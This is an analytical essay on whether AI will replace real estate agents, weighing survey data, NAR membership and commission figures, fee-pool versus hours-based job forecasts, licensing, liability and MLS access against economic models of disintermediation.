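Surveys of the public in 2026 produced much bolder headlines than surveys of agents. Han reported that 53% of consumers would buy a home with no direct human involvement and 82% use AI for real estate information, but only 25% would feel very comfortable completing a purchase alone. In September, *Americans are turning to AI to survive a brutal housing market* (LaForge, 2026) reported that 37% would let AI buy their next home with "minimal human involvement". A month later, the radio station STAR 94.5 published *A third of consumers would replace their real estate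 agent with AI* (2026), an article from Stacker, which distributes articles to local news sites, often for the companies that produce them.

| Question | Share |
|---|---|
| Would buy with no direct human involvement (Han) | 53% |
| Would let AI buy with minimal human involvement (LaForge) | 37% |
| Would replace their agent with AI (STAR 94.5) | about 33% |
| Would feel very comfortable closing alone (Han) | 25% |

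Among the first three answers, the most extreme proposal, buying a house with no human involved, got the most support. This is inconsistent, because anyone willing to do that should also accept a little human involvement, and should certainly be willing to do without an agent. The wording of the question, the choice of respondents or both must therefore account for much of the difference. None of the three answers is a good estimate of how many people would go through with such a purchase.

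The gap between 53% and 25% is easier to understand. It is easy to agree to a purchase without people in a questionnaire, while closing alone brings to mind a specific day with a large sum of money and a stack of documents. The 25% also excludes people who would be only somewhat comfortable. And closing is a poor test of whether buyers need an agent, because agents have little to do there.

Survey questions about what people have already done are more reliable than questions about what they would do. KTRH's *Almost 60 Percent of Home Buyers Have Used AI* (2026), a Houston radio station's report on a Bankrate survey, puts AI use in the past year at almost 80% among Generation Z buyers, 53% among Generation X and 35% among baby boomers. The typical buyer in NAR's 2025 survey was 59, so the group that uses AI most buys relatively few of the homes.

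Companies with something to sell pay for much of this research. Bankrate earns money by sending readers to lenders, so it has more reason to care whether a story about AI and home buying attracts readers than whether the figure is 40% or 60%. A mortgage trade magazine's headline on another survey described buyers as readier for AI than brokers might expect (Sexton, 2026), which is useful to anyone selling AI to brokers. NAR represents agents, so it has an interest in showing that buyers still use them. Its finding that 90% of recent buyers used an agent is compatible with Bankrate's, since most people who used AI evidently used an agent too.

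### Agent numbers, fees and direct sales so far

If AI were already replacing agents, the terms of the fee pool equation should change. The share of sales that use an agent or the commission rate would fall, or the number of agents would drop by more than a smaller fee pool could explain.

Sellers and buyers have both become more likely to use an agent since 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and the average buyer's agent commission was about the same in late 2025 as in early 2024. Duarte and Zhang found a small rise in buyers without an agent, but it coincided with the new commission rules, which are a more likely cause than AI.

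NAR's membership did fall by 9% between 2022 and mid-2026, but the housing market also shrank:

| | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing homes sold | 5.03 million | 4.06 million | −19% |
| Median price | $386,300 | $414,400 | +7% |
| Sales × price | $1.94 trillion | $1.68 trillion | −13% |

With commission rates flat and agents handling a slightly larger share of sales, total commissions fell by roughly 12%. Membership fell by less, so the housing market can explain that whole decline. The comparison is rough because it uses median rather than average prices and the dates don't quite match. It also doesn't rule out a small effect of AI in either direction. For example, AI may have kept some struggling agents in business by cutting the time and money they spend on marketing.

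Four years is a short time to judge AI's effect. Travel agency jobs also declined slowly at first, and the models that score above 80% on GDPval were less than a year old at the end of 2026. The first job losses may also be among people these figures leave out. NAR counts its members, most of whom are agents, while the layoffs Liebowitz announced at Douglas Elliman will affect the office staff who process contracts, prepare marketing and keep the books.

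## How payment, licensing and liability change an automation forecast

Forecasts of jobs lost to AI usually begin with task exposure, which measures only what software could do. To turn that into a number of lost jobs, a forecaster has to assume that the software saves hours in practice, that customers won't want more of the work once it gets quicker, and that whoever pays for the hours will stop paying for the ones no longer needed.

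In a call center, it is fairly safe to assume that saving time reduces the number of workers needed. If software halves the time each call takes and the number of calls stays the same, a company with 100 workers can keep 50 and save the other wages. Home sellers, however, pay a commission that doesn't depend on the agent's hours. At 2.5%, the listing side of a $400,000 sale earns $10,000 whether the job took 20 hours or 80, so an agent who finishes sooner keeps the spare time, and the brokerage has no wages to cut.

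### Two forecasts from the same figures

In October 2026, Americans were buying existing homes at an annual rate of 3.75 million, at a median price of $416,700, according to *US home sales slumped in October to slowest pace* (Veiga, 2026). The arithmetic that follows is an illustration, not a prediction, and assumes that the total commission is 5%, that 92% of sales use agents, and that all 1.44 million NAR members are agents.

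The hours forecast assumes that each agent keeps working the same number of hours a year. Under that assumption, if AI halves the work per sale, half as many agents can handle all the sales, and 720,000 leave.

The fee-pool forecast uses the free-entry equation, in which the number of agents equals total commissions divided by the income that keeps a typical agent in the trade. Total commissions are 3.75 million × $416,700 × 5% × 92%, or $71.9 billion. That is about $50,000 per member before the brokerage's share and expenses. Because the equation doesn't include hours, halving them wouldn't change the forecast number of agents.

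| Illustration | Fee pool | Agents, by the hours forecast | Agents, by the fee-pool forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | $71.9 billion | 1.44 million | 1.44 million |
| Hours per sale halve | $71.9 billion | 0.72 million | 1.44 million |
| Commission rate halves, to 2.5% | $35.9 billion | 1.44 million | 0.72 million |
| A quarter of sellers stop using agents, and so do their buyers | $53.9 billion | 1.08 million | 1.08 million |

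The two forecasts match only in the last row, where customers leave. If those buyers kept their agents and the sellers still paid those agents, the pool would fall by only an eighth, to $62.9 billion, and 1.26 million agents would remain under either forecast.

A forecast based on hours of work doesn't match even the current number of agents. If an agent spends 40 hours on each side of a sale, a year's sales take about 276 million hours, or full-time work for 152,000 people. At 100 hours a side, they take full-time work for 379,000. The country has several times more agents than either figure because commissions, not hours, determine how many people the trade can support.

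The fee-pool forecast is also too simple. Barwick and Pathak estimate that each agent in Boston would sell 73% more houses if the rate halved, which implies about 830,000 agents in the third row instead of 720,000. The number of agents would take time to fall. Han (2026) reports in *NAR 2026 member profile shows Realtors more experienced* that the typical NAR member has 13 years of experience and that 75% of members say they are very certain to stay active for another two years. A smaller fee pool would probably discourage newcomers before it drove out many existing members.

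Saving hours can still eliminate agents' jobs if competition forces agents to pass the savings on to customers. If AI saved 23% of an agent's hours on a sale, as guessed earlier, and commissions fell by the same 23%, total commissions would support about 1.11 million agents. A forecast of job losses based on hours saved therefore rests on the unstated assumption that competition will lower commissions, but price competition among agents has been weak for a century.

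Counting agents is a poor way to tell which forecast is right. Veiga puts the historic norm for home sales at about 5.2 million a year. A return to that level at today's prices would enlarge the pool by 39%, more than enough to hide the loss of a quarter of sellers. A further slump would shrink the pool even if AI had no effect, and some people would surely blame AI.

### Who pays and who gains from automating

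For any occupation, a forecaster can start by asking whether the person who pays for the work can buy less of it and keep the savings. Douglas Elliman pays its office staff and keeps the savings if it dismisses them, so the hours forecast suits those jobs quite well. Appraisers are a mixed case because the borrower usually pays for the appraisal, but the lender decides whether software is good enough and benefits from a faster loan.

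Agents gain most from automating their work. A lasting fall in their fee would suggest that the barrier is weakening. Redfin's average rate for buyer's agents stayed within a range of 0.07 percentage points between early 2024 and late 2025, so a full year below 2.2% would mean a fall about three times the size of that range. Sellers would be most free to refuse the fee when several buyers want their home, but that test will have to wait until fewer homes are for sale. In October there were 1.59 million unsold homes, a supply of 5.1 months, as McBride (2026) reported in *NAR*.

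A large builder might provide an earlier sign. Because it sells thousands of houses, it could cut agents' pay, as Delta did in 1995, and learn fairly soon whether it had lost customers. Builders have lately done the opposite, paying 3% or more to attract buyers' agents in a slow market.

### What the law reserves to people

Some laws let only a licensed person do a task, while others let software do it as long as a licensed person is responsible for the work. The difference matters a great deal for a forecast, because under the looser laws a company can spread that responsibility over many customers. Real estate license laws are mostly of the looser kind, unlike the bans on AI legal advice that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) mention in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*.

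NAR's members average about 2.6 home sales each a year. If a licensed company closed several hundred a year for each licensed person it employed, and regulators in several states did not intervene, the law would no longer be limiting automation much. The legal barrier would also weaken if a state commission ruled that software negotiating for a paying customer needs no license, as New Hampshire's did for a website that only advertised. A rule that a person must approve every message to a client would strengthen the barrier, because it would set a minimum amount of human work per sale.

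### Who bears the loss from an error

Air Canada lost about C$800 over its chatbot's mistake, which a company can easily absorb. An owner who sells a $400,000 house for 7.2% too little loses $28,800 and probably has nobody to sue. People who would bear a loss like that themselves, and can't judge the advice beforehand, may pay a person for it even when the software is better on average.

A company confident in its software could take on the risk by guaranteeing the sale price or buying insurance against bad advice. Agents' insurance costs roughly $56 for each side of a sale. If an insurer offered to cover software for about the same price, that would be good evidence that the software's errors were rare, or at least that they didn't all happen at once. Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Agentic Economy* that companies running marketplaces for AI assistants could offer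 insurance against the assistants' mistakes.

### Whether a rival channel reaches the whole market

Owners sold up to 21% of homes themselves in 1985, before the web, but have mostly sold less than 10% since 2010, according to Florida Realtors (2025). Better technology did not help them much because the MLS remained closed to them. Many of the homes they still sell are mobile homes or in rural areas, so sales without an agent are now a small and unusual part of the market. In the scenario in the last row of the table above, 31% of sellers would have no agent, a much bigger change than a return to the 1985 share.

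The barrier would weaken if an MLS let owners list directly, or if a big portal showed their houses in the same search results as houses listed by agents. The share of sellers using an agent should then fall. A drop of three percentage points over a few years of NAR surveys would be well outside the margin of error. If it happened while the MLS was still closed to owners, it would suggest that they had found another way to reach buyers.

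Other changes could make agents harder to replace. The Consumer Federation of America's *New Report Finds NAR Settlement Has Not Delivered Lower Costs* (2026) describes "pocket listings", homes that brokers market privately, as an emerging threat to buyers. Software that read every public listing would miss them. If these listings became common, a buyer would need an agent, perhaps one at the right firm, to learn what was for sale.

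### What AI can do that websites could not

AI chatbots now give advice on prices and counteroffers, which undermines the usual explanation that agents survived the web because websites supplied information while agents supplied advice. If customers were paying for advice, they have a cheap substitute for part of it.

AI could also change how people choose an agent. Rothschild and colleagues give the example of a woman who stays with her tax preparer because she would have to explain her finances again to a new one. Most home sellers contact only one agent, perhaps for similar reasons. An AI assistant could describe the house to twenty agents and compare their fees the same day. Sellers would still use agents, but there would be downward pressure on commission rates, as in the third row of the table.

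Rothschild and colleagues at Microsoft Research go further, imagining that every consumer has an assistant, every business has its own AI agent, and these programs deal with each other in ordinary language instead of through fixed forms. Platforms such as Amazon and Expedia earn fees partly by making both sides use the same format. If software could bargain with any other software, buyers and sellers might not need the platform. In a home sale, the buyer's assistant could ask the seller's assistant about the roof, the moving date and the lowest price the seller would accept, though a sensible seller would not let the assistant disclose that price.

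They think middlemen might remain because someone still has to help the parties find each other, check that they are genuine, settle disputes and make sure they follow the law. But they expect middlemen to compete harder and earn less, because customers could easily switch between them.

An AI assistant's ability to discuss a sale is separate from whom it is allowed to deal with. A few large companies could keep their assistants inside "walled gardens", or anyone's assistant could deal with anyone else's on an open network. American housing already has something like a walled garden in the multiple listing service (MLS). A buyer's assistant may be able to discuss any house in the country, but the seller's side decides whether to answer, and a broker usually controls the listing. Most assistants still use websites by imitating a person's clicks, and companies that depend on advertising have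 reason to block them.

The new commission rules strengthen the case that AI differs from earlier technologies. Software that did half of an agent's job used to be worth little to buyers, because they were already paying for the whole job through the price of the home. Since August 2024 buyers have been freer to bargain for that money, which gives AI an advantage that earlier technologies never had, though most sellers still pay the buyer's agent.

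### A model of when people bypass the middleman

*Flattening Supply Chains* (Ali, Immorlica and colleagues, 2025) models when a cheaper technology removes a middleman. The middleman in the model is a creator who uses the technology to make digital content, such as an illustration, for customers who pay a fixed fee. The customers can also use the technology to make their own.

Let w be the quality of the content, which is also its value to a customer, and let k × g(w) be the cost of making it, where k falls as the technology improves. A customer working alone gets at most

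V = the largest possible value of w − k × g(w)

To keep customers who pay a fee α, the creator has to offer quality of at least V + α. The creator makes the content once and sells it to C customers, so the profit is

α × C − k × g(V + α)

For illustration, take ten customers, a fee of 1, and g(w) = w²/2, which makes V equal to 1/(2k):

| Cost level k | Value of making your own | Quality the creator must offer | Creator's cost | Creator's profit |
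|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.025 | 1.025 | 10.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 6 | 1.8 | 8.2 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 51 | 13.0 | −3.0 |

The creator survives only when the technology is neither too expensive nor too cheap. When it is expensive, the fees don't cover the cost of anything worth buying. When it is very cheap, customers do so well alone that staying ahead of them would cost the creator more than the fees bring in.

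Ali and colleagues modeled a creator of content, so applying their results to real estate is a stretch, but two of their variations are relevant. If the creator has to do some new work for each customer, like a designer adjusting a standard wedding invitation, the creator survives over a narrower range of costs. Agents do most of their work anew for each sale, which would narrow their range too. If the fee rises with quality, but not too steeply, the creator can survive at any cost level. Agents' rates hardly vary with experience, so their pay looks more like a fixed fee, under which the creator survives only at some cost levels.

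The model leaves out what protects agents. Its customers lose only the creator's work when they do without the creator, whereas a home seller who does without an agent also loses access to the MLS, and a buyer who does may not get the commission back. The model is therefore a better guide to what would happen after those barriers weakened than to what will happen while they hold. It also suggests that the change could be sudden. In the third line of the table the creator still earns nearly as much as ever, and in the fourth every customer has left. Real sellers differ in patience and skill, so they would leave at different times, but years of steady use of agents would still give little warning of a decline.

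### How fast institutions change

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to improve quickly and transform society, but at a pace set more by people and organizations than by the models' capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar argument earlier in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where they also classed electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies despite their enormous effects.

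The history of home sales since 1995 fits this view well. The 2024 rule change is a particularly good example, because the rule changed within ten months of the verdict while the commission rate stayed the same.

Kapoor and colleagues also warn that identifying a barrier isn't enough. When someone points out that clinical trials will slow down new drugs however quickly AI discovers them, they agree and then ask how the trials could be made faster. The same applies to the four questions above. Brokers run the MLS, but the Justice Department has already forced NAR to change its listing rules once, and a court or a legislature could force another change.

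They also see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do research independently, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Selling a home involves both kinds of task. Anyone with the rules at hand can check whether a disclosure form is complete, but nobody can tell for certain whether $410,000 was the right asking price. AI will probably take over the forms well before sellers trust it to set the price.

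These three accounts conflict less than they seem to. Rothschild and colleagues mostly describe pressure on the fee, Ali and colleagues describe customers leaving, and Kapoor and colleagues describe how long such changes take. None of them has data on home sales. The view that change is slow has the best record so far, but its record would look much the same in the years just before a sudden change.

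### Why past failures are weak evidence

Laplace's rule of succession is one simple way to estimate, from thirty years of failed forecasts, the chance that the next one will come true. After n failures and no successes, the rule gives the next attempt a chance of 1 / (n + 2). If we count websites, discount brokers, iBuyers and the new commission rules as four failures, the chance for AI is one in six.

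Even that figure gives the record too much weight, because the four attempts were not independent. In most of them the newcomer still needed the MLS and the cooperation of buyers' agents. If one barrier defeated all four, the record is closer to a single failure, and the rule gives a one in three chance of success. The rule also assumes that every attempt has the same chance, which people who think AI is different deny. Both numbers are far too high to treat the matter as settled, though neither is a forecast.

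Travel agents are also a warning that a forecast can look wrong before it comes true. Predictions of their decline looked wrong in 1997, when their jobs were at a peak.
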